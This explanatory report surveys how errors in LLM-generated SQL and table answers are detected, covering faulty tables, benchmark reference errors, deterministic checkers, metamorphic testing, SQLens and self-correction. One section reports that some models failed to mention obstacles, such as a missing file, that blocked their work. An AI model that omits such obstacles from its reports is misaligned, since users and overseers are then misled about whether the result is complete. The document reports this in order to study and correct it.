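Some of the differences in output columns are trivial. One query returned an opening year and then a staff size, as the question had asked, but failed because the reference had them in the opposite order. Among the errors likely to change a figure, those in joins and aggregation are the most common. Mishra and colleagues roughly estimate that aggregation caused an even larger share of GPT-4o-mini's 174 wrong results: 60% to 70% came from grouping at the wrong level, for instance by customer when the question asked for each customer in each month, and 15% to 20% each came from joins and filters.

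### Faults in the data

All these mistakes can happen even when the tables are sound, and real tables often aren't. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark question about how many posts appeared on one day in 2010. Two tables record creation dates for the same posts but have different numbers of rows, so two sensible queries give different counts.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models cope with such faults. It used an existing set of tables that contain missing values, impossible values, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions between columns. To get the right answer, a model has to correct a faulty value if the rest of the table shows what it should be, and otherwise leave the row out. If the shop's staff had entered −1 for Cal's unknown amount, a plain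 sum would give 179, but the right answer under this rule would be 180.

The researchers compared having the model read the table and reply directly with letting it run Python. They tested both methods on 154 tables in three versions: the original, a copy with every relevant fault marked, and a copy with those faults already repaired.

| Model | Method | Original | Faults marked | Faults repaired |
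|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | Reading | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen Plus | Code | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Reading | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Code | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Reading | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Code | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

The models nearly always got the right answer on the repaired tables when they used code. When they read the same tables directly, MiniMax-M2.5 got about a third of the answers wrong and the other two models got most of them wrong, which fits the miscounting and misreading that other researchers found on simpler tasks. Code therefore removed most of the arithmetic and copying errors, and the errors that remained on the original tables came mostly from failing to handle bad data.

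Code made MiniMax-M2.5 less accurate on the original tables but much more accurate on the repaired ones, so the model can evidently use the tool. Perhaps its programs computed with faulty values that a reader would have noticed, but the study does not test this. In a larger run with 313 tables, 53 of them free of faults, code again lowered MiniMax-M2.5's accuracy, from 44.4% to 32.6%, but raised that of the other four models by 10 to 42 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest accuracy with code, at 59.7%.

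Marking the faults helped surprisingly little. The wrong cells were marked and the models were told to correct them or exclude the row, yet accuracy changed by between −3.9 and +11 points, with margins of error wide enough to allow for no improvement. When the models used code, accuracy was 39 to 59 points higher on repaired tables than on marked ones. A check that only warns that row 4 looks wrong therefore leaves the harder decision, what to do about it, to whoever receives the warning.

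The position of a fault also affects whether a model notices it. When the researchers moved the faulty rows from the top of the table to the bottom, which did not affect the correct answer, models reading the table found all of them more often. The rate rose from 61% to 73% for Qwen Plus and from 44% to 61% for GPT-5 Mini. Spreading the rows out made them harder to find. So the researchers built a procedure in which the model inspects five shuffled copies of the table, combines the lists of suspected faults, and then repairs the table in Python with detailed guidance. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points over code alone, to at most 67.7%. With this procedure, Qwen Plus found every faulty row in 111 of the tables but still gave wrong answers for 39 of them. It also reported faulty rows in 10 of the 13 tables that had no fault relevant to the question.

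Newer models do well when asked to look for faults in data. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SLEUTHBENCH*, planted problems in public datasets and asked what was wrong, for example which label in a column meant "missing". Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, got 83.8% of these questions right using Python. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used different tables and models. But noticing a problem while answering an ordinary question, such as one about March sales, is probably harder than finding one on request.

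### Obstacles the reply leaves out

A model may also work around a problem without mentioning it. Suppose the shop exports its sales as one file per week and the file for the last week of March is missing. A program that loads whatever files it finds will add up the other weeks without an error. The total is correct for those weeks and misleading only if the model calls it "March sales".

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Such an omission is hard to catch by reviewing the query, because the query correctly totals the data it has.

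### Misread questions and ambiguous ones

Now suppose the shop refunded Ana's 30 for order 3. March sales were 250 before the refund (gross sales) and 220 after it (net sales). The question "What were our sales in March?" could mean either. A model that reads the table directly and accidentally skips order 3 also gets 220, so the number alone isn't enough to tell whether 220 is a mistake or the figure the person wanted.

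If the person asks for net sales and gets 250, the model has misread the question, because the question had one reasonable meaning and the query computed something else. *FALCON* has a more obvious example, in which a model asked who did not win an award returns all the winners. An ambiguous question is a different problem. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, call a question ambiguous when it has several reasonable interpretations that lead to different results on the database, or when it leaves unclear what the output should contain.

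Two of their cases show the difference between a mistaken query and an ambiguous question. In a database of forum posts, separate tables record each post's owner and its editors. "Posted by" plainly refers to the owner, so a query that uses the editors is wrong. In a medical database, the patient table and the examination table both have a diagnosis column. A question about the "doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either, and the model can't settle it by reading more carefully.

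The formal definition of a semantic error, O(q, D) ≠ O(Q, D), assumes that the question Q has one correct output. An ambiguous question has several readings, Q₁ to Qₖ, and the query's output needs only to match one of them:

O(q, D) ∈ {O(Q₁, D), …, O(Qₖ, D)}

A check that uses only the question and the data can establish at best that the figure is correct under one reading of the question. It can't establish that the person wanted that reading, because that information is in the person's head or in the company's accounting rules.

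One remedy is to give the model written definitions of business terms. Lin and colleagues include these in the database description they give their model, for example that "revenue" means price times quantity. Another is to ask the user, as *AskWise* does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. Assumptions are fine as long as the reply states them. For example, "250, before refunds" lets a reader who wanted refunds deducted object.

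Benchmarks usually record one answer per question, so they can rarely accommodate questions with more than one reasonable answer. *AskWise* had two references, which was sometimes still too few. One query counted friends for all 16 students, including two with no recorded friendships, whom both references left out. Someone asking how many friends each student has might well prefer the longer list.

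### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

In January 2026, Jin and colleagues published an audit of two widely used benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. BIRD has 1,534 development questions, many with a hint that explains terms or formulas, and Mini-Dev is a selection of 500 of them (498 after removing duplicates). Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions about large company databases. Only 121 of its reference queries were public, so the audit covers those.

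In the first of its three stages, an AI reviewer called SAR-Agent checked every question, hint and reference query. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, wrote small test queries, ran them on the database and used the results to decide what to test next, for up to 30 rounds, and then wrote a report. In the second stage, two of the four researchers separately judged every case the agent had flagged, and all four discussed the disagreements. In the third, they searched the same databases for more instances of the mistakes they had found. For BIRD, they also added errors from an earlier list by the company Arcwise.

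| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the audit | 498 | 121 |
| The agent flagged | 274 | 79 |
| The researchers confirmed | 228 | 70 |
| The third stage added | 35 | 6 |
| Total with an error | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The hint equates these grades with "K-12", and the reference query uses the K-12 enrolment column. K-12 includes kindergarten, so the column counts children the question excludes.

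People who write SQL for benchmarks evidently make many of the same mistakes as models. The most common error was misunderstanding the data, which affected 152 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples. For instance, some events in a student club's database have several budget rows, and the annotators forgot to add them up. Of the same 263 examples, 78 were ambiguous, 77 had a query that contradicted the question's wording, and 28 relied on wrong background knowledge (an example can have several faults). In four Spider queries, a join or similar operation repeated rows and nothing removed the duplicates. Four other Spider queries were supposed to include the end date but stopped at midnight as that day began. The same mistake in a shop's March report would leave out sales on 31 March.

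The two totals count any example with a flaw in the question, the hint or the query, and some of these flaws are matters of judgement. Jin, Choi and colleagues put the Spider figure at 66.1% in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a companion paper by the same team. Zhou and colleagues, whose two reviewers agreed on 86% of cases before discussion, note that other audits of BIRD and the original Spider found error rates from 7% to over 50%, depending on the method and on what counted as an error. Even a much stricter definition would probably leave too many errors to ignore.

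The researchers confirmed 83% of the agent's flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider, although they could see its explanations, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Arcwise's list is a fairer test of recall because its experts compiled it separately. The agent found 138 of the 161 errors on that list, or 86%. On BIRD, 235 examples turned out to be sound and 46 flags were unconfirmed, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 20%. A review cost $0.44 per question on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider, which is cheap for checking a benchmark but less so for checking every question a company's staff might ask.

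### Re-ranking sixteen systems

To see whether the errors mattered, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. In 41 cases they changed the reference query, in 19 the question and in 17 the hint. They also altered the data behind six questions so that wrong queries would no longer give the right result. One of these asked for the slowest time on a particular lap, and the database held lap times as text. Text sorts character by character, so 11 minutes comes before 2 minutes, but no lap in the data was long enough to expose the fault. The researchers added one that was. (If the shop held its amounts as text, its largest March order would be 70, because "7" sorts after "1".)

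They then ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions. Twelve scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, and MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its accuracy rose slightly, because many others gained more. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample, where 1 means an identical order.

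With 100 questions, chance alone could easily move a system's score by about four points, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be noise. A gain of 19 points is too large to be noise, but part of it may come from the clearer questions and hints, which made the task easier as well as the scoring fairer.

CHESS's results isolate the effect of the scoring. On 12 questions, CHESS went from wrong to right when the researchers corrected only the reference query. In 11 of these, the query it had written for the original version already matched the correction. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten DISTINCT inside COUNT, the same mistake that gives the shop four customers instead of three. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had left out DISTINCT on two of the same questions, and was marked right before the correction and wrong after it.

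### Corrections to the benchmarks

The audit used the first release of Mini-Dev and Spider's queries as of August 2025, and both benchmarks have changed since those versions. The BIRD team updated Mini-Dev in July 2025 and released a revised development set in November, after five PhD researchers and a group of engineers had reviewed every question (BIRD-SQL, 2025).

The November release fixed only some of the errors. Zhou and colleagues had found errors in 68 of 200 random questions from an earlier version. The release changed 21 of those 68 and left 47 unchanged, so at least 23.5% of the sample was still wrong. Their estimate of 37% for the whole development set refers to the earlier version. In the BIRD team's own test of the new release, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69%. With so many faulty references left, it is unclear how much of the other 31% was due to model errors.

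The auditors released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, one with only the queries fixed and one with the questions and hints fixed too. According to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), the fuller version changes 26.5% of the queries, 17.7% of the questions and 19.4% of the hints. That paper also notes that no one has published a large correction of BIRD's training questions, so models trained on them may be learning the mistakes. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 questions in the development set. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) accepted 1,193 of the 1,534 development queries because three language models agreed on them. This method is quick, but it misses any mistake that all three models share with the annotator. Because the versions differ, two scores "on BIRD" may be based on different questions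 or answers.

The Spider team updated its reference queries on 29 October 2025, according to Jin and colleagues, and XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* also announces a repair to the scoring software. Neither source gives an error rate for the new queries. The top system on the leaderboard scores 90.31%, which would be strange if most references were still wrong. The update may have fixed many of them, the remaining faults may rarely change a result, or the leading systems may have learned to reproduce the references' quirks. The audit found seven questions that a system could pass only by deleting quotation marks, a step the questions never mentioned. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* adds that reference answers go out of date when the database is live, and recommends fixed snapshots.

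### How a wrong reference makes a good check look bad

Wrong references do even more damage when researchers test a check, because they use the references to decide which answers the check should have flagged. Take 100 invented answers, of which 80 are really right and 20 really wrong, and suppose that 20 of the 100 reference answers are wrong:

| | Reference is right | Reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|
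| Answer is really right | 64 score as right | 16 score as wrong |
| Answer is really wrong | 16 score as wrong | 2 score as wrong, 2 score as right |

The two wrong answers that score as right make the same mistake as the reference, as SFT CodeS-15B did. In total, 66 answers score as right and 34 as wrong.

A perfect check would flag the 20 answers that are really wrong and nothing else. Of those 20, 18 are among the 34 answers scored as wrong, so the check's measured recall would be 53%. The other two are among the 66 scored as right, so its measured false-alarm rate would be 3%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the check misses nearly half of all errors.

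A check that repeated the annotators' mistakes would score much better on the benchmark. It would accept `COUNT(customer)` whenever the annotator had and object whenever an answer differed from the annotator's, giving it 100% recall and no false alarms. In use, though, it would object to 16 right answers and accept two wrong ones. The benchmark also penalizes a check that asks what the person meant when a question is ambiguous, because it counts this as a false alarm whenever the model's guess happened to match the reference.

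People can get around this by reviewing the cases where the check and the reference disagree. In the invented example there are only 18 such cases, and a reviewer would find that the check was right in all of them, having passed 16 right answers and flagged two wrong ones.

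## Checks that recompute or constrain the answer

Real users' questions come without reference answers, but ordinary code can still check an answer against the data, either by testing whether a figure is possible or by recomputing it a different way. These deterministic checks take little compute, but it is easy to build one on the same mistake it should catch.

### Types, ranges and limits

The simplest checks test the form of the answer. Sales should be a number, and a count should be a whole number that isn't negative. In the shop example, such a check catches the blank returned when a query uses "march" instead of "March", but not the answer 490, which has the right form.

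The data can provide tighter limits. The answer of 490 for March sales is more than 290, the total value of all five orders. It is also more than 400, the most that four orders can total if the largest is worth 100. Either limit is enough to detect the error here, but both get looser as a database grows. The faulty join roughly doubles the March figure, and in a shop with five years of records, twice one month's sales would still be far below the total for all orders. A limit can also reject a correct answer. If the shop recorded refunds as negative amounts, March sales could correctly be more than the total for March and April together.

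The answer "4 customers" is harder to rule out because it is a positive whole number and no larger than the number of March orders. The only limit that excludes it is the number of different customers in the whole table, which is three. One more customer who bought something only in April would raise that limit to four and let the answer pass. The check also has to count each customer only once. `COUNT(customer)` over the whole table gives 5 because it counts rows, the same mistake the query makes, so 4 would pass.

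### Totals that should agree

A control total is a figure that someone works out separately in order to compare a result with it. A bookkeeper might add up a stack of invoices by hand, enter them into a computer and see whether the computer's total matches. Reports often use a cheaper version, which tests whether the parts add up to the whole. Here is that test on the shop's sales:

| | From the joined table | From the orders table |
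|---|---|---|
| March | 490 | 250 |
| April | 40 | 40 |
| Sum of the two months | 530 | 290 |
| Grand total, queried separately | 530 | 290 |

The faulty figures pass because 490 and 40 do add up to 530. The join repeats the same orders in the monthly totals and in the grand total, so the two agree. A check must not reuse the step it is checking, here the join. Summing the orders table alone, with `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders`, shows that the total should be 290, not 530.

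The same applies to accounting identities, which are equations that hold by definition, such as net sales = gross sales − refunds, or total = number of orders × average order. If all three figures come from the joined table, the second identity holds, since 7 × 70 = 490. If the number of orders comes from the orders table instead, the average is 490 ÷ 4 = 122.5, which is impossible because the largest order is 100.

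Sometimes even the original table isn't independent enough to check an answer against. If the file for the last week of March is missing, totals computed from the remaining files will still agree with each other. A figure from outside the files, such as the number of receipts the till printed that month, would reveal the gap.

### Result checking in computer science

Computer scientists have been studying what makes a good check since the 1980s. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders, 2017) credits Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan with introducing probabilistic checkers, which test a program's output on a given input without trying to prove that the program is right on every input. A familiar example is checking the solution to an equation by substituting it back in.

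Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. Blum and Kannan's checker receives the program, an input x and a number k that sets how certain the verdict should be. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker rejects P(x) with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either verdict. Running P a second time doesn't meet the conditions, because it repeats any fault in the program and can reveal only a temporary hardware fault. Running a different program known to be right would meet them, but anyone who had one would not need P. Blum and Kannan therefore wanted a checker to be much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time it spends calling P. A checker that fast has to work differently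 from P. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, reviewed the approach as a way to make software more reliable while it is in use.

A total depends on every row, so a checker for a total has to read most of the data. Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders instead reduce the communication between machines. They check totals by group, such as sales by month, when the data are spread over many machines and a bug or memory fault could corrupt the result without an error message.

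Their method can catch errors that an ordinary control total misses. Suppose a program wrongly files Cal's 70 under April and reports 180 for March and 110 for April. The grand total is still 290, so comparing grand totals doesn't reveal the error. The checker instead assigns each month at random to one of *d* buckets and adds up the amounts in each bucket twice, once from the original rows and once from the reported monthly totals. If the two months are in different buckets, the rows give 250 and 40 while the report gives 180 and 110, and the check fails. The checker misses the error only if both months land in the same bucket, which happens with probability 1/*d*.

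To keep the numbers small, the checker stores only remainders after dividing by a random number between *r* and 2*r*. Two different sums can have the same remainder, so the probability of missing an error in one round is at most

1/r + 1/d.

With 37 buckets and *r* = 256, the chance of accepting a wrong result is about 3%. Three rounds with fresh random choices reduce it to 3 in 100,000. The checker never rejects a correct result, and in the researchers' experiments it added little overhead to the computation.

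Checking a largest or smallest value requires extra information. To confirm that the shop's largest order is 100, the checker has to see that no order exceeds 100, and the program has to point to an order worth 100. With only the first check, a reported maximum of 150 would also pass. Researchers call this supporting information a certificate. Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders warn that a certificate can contain the same flaw as the result, so the checker has to verify it too.

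The guarantee covers only the step from the checker's input to the result. A checker given the joined table will accept 490 and 40, because those are the correct totals of the joined rows, but one given the orders table will almost certainly reject them. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and someone has to decide which table counts as the input.

Checkers can have bugs too. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) reports case studies that used formal methods to validate checkers from LEDA, a commercial software library, and one of the studies found an error. This gives the shop a reason to prefer a one-line sum over a long checking program.

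### Recomputing by a different route

Recomputation can be very effective when the second calculation is separate from the first. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a benchmark whose answers depend on counting how many small programs turn a given input into a given output. The researchers did the counting with a fast GPU program and compared it with a plain Python version on 511 inputs; all the counts matched. Before releasing the benchmark, they recomputed its stored answers with independent code and found two defects that none of their accuracy measures had revealed.

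Recomputing a total in another programming language does not catch a faulty join if both programs use it. In the shop example, the SQL query and its pandas version both give the wrong total, 490. A useful second route avoids the join or first reduces the items table to one row per order.

Recomputation also depends on having the right numbers to start from. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LAVA*, built a system for a Canadian bank that checks mortgage documents against business rules. For arithmetic rules, a model writes a formula and ordinary code calculates the result. A second model then compares the formula and result with the rule, and can send the formula back for up to two rewrites. The researchers tested the system on about 1,000 scanned documents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, removing or weakening one part at a time. These are the failure rates for the harder of two groups of arithmetic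 rules:

| Version of the system | Failures |
|---|---|
| Complete | 7% |
| Model does the arithmetic itself | 56% |
| Code does the arithmetic, but the document is plain text without layout marks | 48% |
| Code does the arithmetic, but the model sees only page images | 66% |

Moving the arithmetic into code helped a lot, but the version without it also lacked the second model's review, which may account for some of the difference. In the last two rows, the system still did the arithmetic in code but failed about half the time or more, presumably because the model often took the wrong figures from the page. In the simpler group of arithmetic rules, letting the model do its own arithmetic raised failures only from 5% to 10%.

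### Changing the input

Another kind of test, which software testers call metamorphic testing, changes the input and checks whether the answer changes as expected. *MT-Teql* (2020), which applied it to text-to-SQL, explains the idea with the sine function. Since sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), a program that gives different results for the two has a bug, and a tester can find it without knowing the correct value.

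In the shop, a tester could copy the database, make one change and rerun the same query:

| Query | Change to the copy | Answer should | Answer becomes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March sales, 490 | Double every amount | Double to 980 | 980 | Pass |
| March sales, 490 | Add an April order | Stay at 490 | 490 | Pass |
| March sales, 490 | Add an item to order 1, same amount | Stay at 490 | 590 | Fail |
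| March customers, 4 | Add a March order from a new customer | Rise to 5 | 5 | Pass |
| March customers, 4 | Add another March order from Ben | Stay at 4 | 5 | Fail |

The last test catches "4 customers", which the obvious range tests could not. Both successful tests change something that shouldn't affect the answer. Listing another item in an order doesn't change what the customer paid, and a repeat order doesn't create a new customer. The tester has to know these facts about the business to choose the tests. A tester who only doubled the amounts would wrongly conclude that the sales query was sound.

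The method also works when a model reads the data directly. If someone adds a word to a list of eleven, the model's count must rise by one. Qwen 2.5 32B tended to answer 12 for eleven words, so it would often answer 12 for both lists and fail the check.

Many tests for text-to-SQL change the question or the description of the database instead of the data. *MT-Teql* makes changes that should preserve the meaning and looks for inconsistent queries. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes MRSQLGen, which rewrites the question to target particular kinds of error and compares the results of the two queries. Neither approach needs a reference query, but a model that omits DISTINCT under both wordings will answer 4 both times and pass. Tests that change the data are better at finding such consistent mistakes, because they use a fact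 about the shop instead of a second answer from the model.

Published results for these methods usually come as F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reports that SQLHD, a system that uses two stages of metamorphic testing, reached F1 scores of 69% to 83% on Spider and BIRD. F1 depends heavily on the share of answers that are wrong. If 60% are wrong, a system that flags every answer, right or wrong, gets an F1 of 75%.

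### SQLens: many weak signals

A company can write good checks for a few important figures, but its staff will ask questions those checks don't cover. SQLens, a system by Gong and colleagues, therefore looks for general signs of error in any query.

The question about women who opened accounts at one bank branch shows why the system checks more than the result. The query originally returns 0, which is easy to flag. Correcting the two mismatched values changes the answer to 23, which looks normal, but the query still has two faults. It matches client numbers with account numbers, although the database defines no such link, and it uses an accounts table it doesn't need. Code can detect both faults from the structure of the database, without knowing the right answer.

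SQLens uses nine signals from the database and five from the model, which it collects in a single call. This table shows how each performed on queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for BIRD with a basic prompt:

| Signal | What triggers it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From the database** | | | |
| Abnormal result | Result is empty, or a column is all zeros or all blanks | 99% | 16.1% |
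| Suboptimal join tree | Query joins more tables than it needs | 46% | 14.3% |
| Empty predicate | A filter matches no rows when run alone | 85% | 11.9% |
| Value ambiguity | A value also occurs in a column that seems to fit better | 54% | 7.1% |
| Table similarity | Another table has the same columns | 67% | 5.6% |
| Incorrect GROUP BY | Query groups rows but computes nothing for each group | 40% | 2.4% |
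| Incorrect join predicate | Join pairs columns that the database doesn't link | 100% | 1.9% |
| Unnecessary subquery | Query has more than three smaller queries inside it | 33% | 0.3% |
| Incorrect filter in subquery | Filter expects one value and gets several | No flags | No flags |
| **From the model** | | | |
| Self-check | Model judges the query wrong | 61% | 10.0% |
| Question–clause linking | Model doubts that part of the query fits the question | 53% | 3.9% |
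| Column ambiguity | A similar column could also answer the question | 69% | 1.9% |
| Evidence violation | Query contradicts the question or its hint | 61% | 1.9% |
| Insufficient evidence | Question and hint leave the meaning unclear | 29% | 1.5% |

About 41% of these queries were wrong, so flagging queries at random would give a precision of about 41%. The abnormal-result signal flagged 96 queries, and 95 of them were wrong. The signal for unnecessary tables is barely better than chance, because an extra table often leaves the result unchanged.

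That signal would catch the shop's query for March sales, which doesn't need the items table. If the user also asked how many items the shop sold, the query could properly use columns from both tables, and the 490 would pass. None of the database signals detects a missing DISTINCT, so "4 customers" would pass them all.

### Combining the signals

SQLens combines the signals by weak supervision, a method for learning from many unreliable labels when nobody has the correct ones. Each signal either labels a query as wrong or abstains. Three extra rules label a query as right, one when no signal fires at all, one when no database signal fires and one when no model signal fires. Together these labels form a list Λ for each query. A statistical model then chooses its parameters θ to make the observed lists as probable as possible:

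minimise −log Σ_Y p_θ(Λ, Y).

Y is whether the query is right or wrong, which is unknown, so the formula adds up both possibilities. The statistical model estimates each signal's reliability from how the signals agree and disagree. It then produces a probability that each query is wrong, and SQLens trains a classifier on those probabilities, so the method needs no reference answers for training.

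Gong and colleagues report that SQLens beat the best form of model self-evaluation by 25.78 in F1, which is an average gap in percentage points over seven combinations of benchmark and query-writing system. For the basic prompt on BIRD, the details are less impressive:

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Verdicts that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges its own query | 58% | 10% | about 5% | 60.5% | 17% |
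| SQLens | 58% | 49% | about 24% | 64.6% | 53% |
| Flag every query | 41% | 100% | 100% | 41% | 58% |

SQLens finds almost five times as many wrong queries as the model does, but it also flags about a quarter of the correct ones. F1 is a poor measure here because flagging every query would score higher than SQLens, as shown in the bottom row, which is calculated from the share of wrong queries. Correct verdicts rise from 60.5% to 64.6%, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the F1 gap suggests. When the researchers trained the classifier on reference answers instead, precision rose to 72% and recall fell to 32%.

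### Repairing the flagged queries

SQLens also tries to repair queries. It gives the model a report on one problem at a time, with the suspect part of the query and an instruction for fixing it, then runs the signals again. At the end, a model compares the original query with the revision and keeps the one it prefers. Gong and colleagues compared this with self-reflection, in which the model rereads its query with no outside information. They tested both on queries from four systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

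| Source of the queries | Right at the start | Self-reflection fixed / broke | SQLens fixed / broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 59.1% | 22 / 21 | 66 / 16 |
| DIN-SQL | 39.5% | 233 / 24 | 303 / 20 |
| MAC-SQL | 60.0% | 39 / 27 | 78 / 18 |
| CHESS | 67.9% | 23 / 11 | 40 / 12 |

With the basic prompt, self-reflection produced a net gain of one correct query, while SQLens produced a net gain of 50. SQLens had a fix rate of about 11% and a break rate of just under 2%. The specific reports evidently help, and so does giving them to the model one at a time. When the model received them all at once, it fixed 47 queries and broke 17, for a net gain of 30.

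The paper's headline gain of up to 20 percentage points comes from DIN-SQL, which started with far more wrong queries than the other three. Self-reflection alone raised DIN-SQL's accuracy by 15 points. SQLens added 1.8 points for CHESS, the strongest of the four. The tests used a 2024 model and BIRD's error-prone reference queries, so the gains could well differ for current models.

Finding an error is much easier than repairing it. The abnormal-result signal flagged 40 of MAC-SQL's queries, all of them wrong, but repairs guided by that signal alone fixed only four. An empty result doesn't show the model what to write instead. In other cases, the model failed to act on a report that identified the problem, or the new query differed from the reference only in which columns it returned. SQLens makes about five model calls per query and takes up to 30 seconds, and it is intended for debugging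 in the background rather than for live questions.

### What a verdict rests on

A green tick beside an answer could mean that the model reread its work, that code recomputed the total, or that the total matched the shop's till. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, sorts checks by two things: where the condition being checked comes from and what a pass guarantees. The scheme has six levels, shown here with the shop's data where an example fits:

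| Level | What the verdict rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own statement | The model reports that 490 is correct |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the question or the code | The answer is a single number |
| L2 | An independent reference known to be right | The answer matches the till's total for March |
| L3 | A procedure that settles one property completely | The list of March customers matches the full list in the database |
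| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | A programming language that rules out certain memory errors |
| L5 | A guarantee for any property whatever | Impossible |

Yin puts recomputation on the border between L1 and L2 because it certifies that the computation is correct, but not that the answer is. Adding up the March amounts in the orders table proves that they total 250, but it doesn't prove that the user wanted sales before refunds. If someone entered Ana's order as 100 instead of 10, the recomputed total will also include the extra 90.

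The step from L2 to L3 concerns missing items. In one of Yin's mathematics problems, the right values of *a* were 0 and 2, and the model gave only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked, so the check passed. If C is the set of values the model proposed and P(x) means that x is a solution, the check established

for every c in C, P(c),

while a complete answer also requires

for every x, if P(x) then x is in C.

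The same thing happens with data. If a model lists Ana and Ben as the March customers, both names are correct, but the list is missing Cal. A model that skips order 3 and reports sales of 220 may have correctly copied every amount it used. Checking each cited value therefore can't show that a total or count is right. The code has to compare the model's rows with all the rows that qualify, which is simple in a database once someone has defined which rows qualify.

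### When the model writes its own test

An obvious shortcut is to ask the model for a test along with its answer. In the shop example, the model might return 490 and propose that the monthly totals should add up to the grand total. Ordinary code would run the test and find that both equal 530. The code is deterministic, but its verdict still depends on the model's join.

Yin calls this trust recursion and observed it in a system that used DeepSeek's chat model to solve mathematics problems. The model split each problem into parts, and a program verified them. The program passed all 42 of its own test cases, but it could check only what the model gave it. Sometimes the model gave it the wrong subproblem, and sometimes the model itself stated the condition that the program then verified. In other cases the steps were right, but the model made an error when combining them into a final answer,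 which the program never received.

On 20 problems, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right every time. The verifier could not have improved on a perfect score, so the experiment gives little evidence about harder problems. It shows that splitting up a task to check it can introduce errors. Yin suggests that the system's benefit is in reporting errors rather than improving accuracy, but did not measure how often the reports were right.

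A smaller experiment on medical diagnosis was more encouraging. In three fictional cases, the model gave firm conclusions without enough evidence. After some adjustment, a simple rule that checked the case record for the necessary information flagged all three without a false alarm. A human reviewer had marked one of them correct. The sample is tiny, and Yin wrote both the rule and the cases' final verdicts. The levels are also somewhat subjective. Models that applied the scheme separately agreed fairly well with one another but only moderately with Yin, and no independent people have tried it.

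Yin's advice is sensible regardless. The model should translate the question, code should check the answer, and a person should set the condition beforehand. For the shop, whoever keeps the accounts could specify that sales totals must match the orders table and that a customer who orders twice counts as one customer. Each rule takes a minute to write, and neither depends on how the model produced its answer.

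## Retrying and self-correction

When a check rejects an answer, the obvious next step is to send it back to the model for another try. Whether this helps depends largely on what information the system includes with the rejected answer.

### Three kinds of retry

Suppose the model has written a faulty query for March sales. The system can respond in different ways, depending on the fault:

| Fault in the query | Result | What the system can send back |
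|---|---|---|
| `SUM(price)` | Error, no such column | The error message |
| `month = 'march'` | Blank | The blank result, marked as suspicious |
| Needless join to items | 490 | A request to look again |

The error message identifies the column that doesn't exist. The blank result is weaker evidence because it doesn't locate the fault, but it shows that no row with an amount matched the filter, so the model can look up how the shop writes its months. Both give the model information from the database that it didn't have when it wrote the query, while a request to look again adds no new fact about the data.

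Information theory makes this precise. Let T be the right answer, X everything the model had when it first replied, and Y its reply. The model produced Y from X, perhaps with some randomness, so

I(T; X, Y) = I(T; X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rereading Y therefore can't reveal anything about T that X didn't already contain. A response from the database can. This doesn't prove that rereading is useless, because X may already determine the answer, as it does in an arithmetic problem, and the model may just need to do more work.

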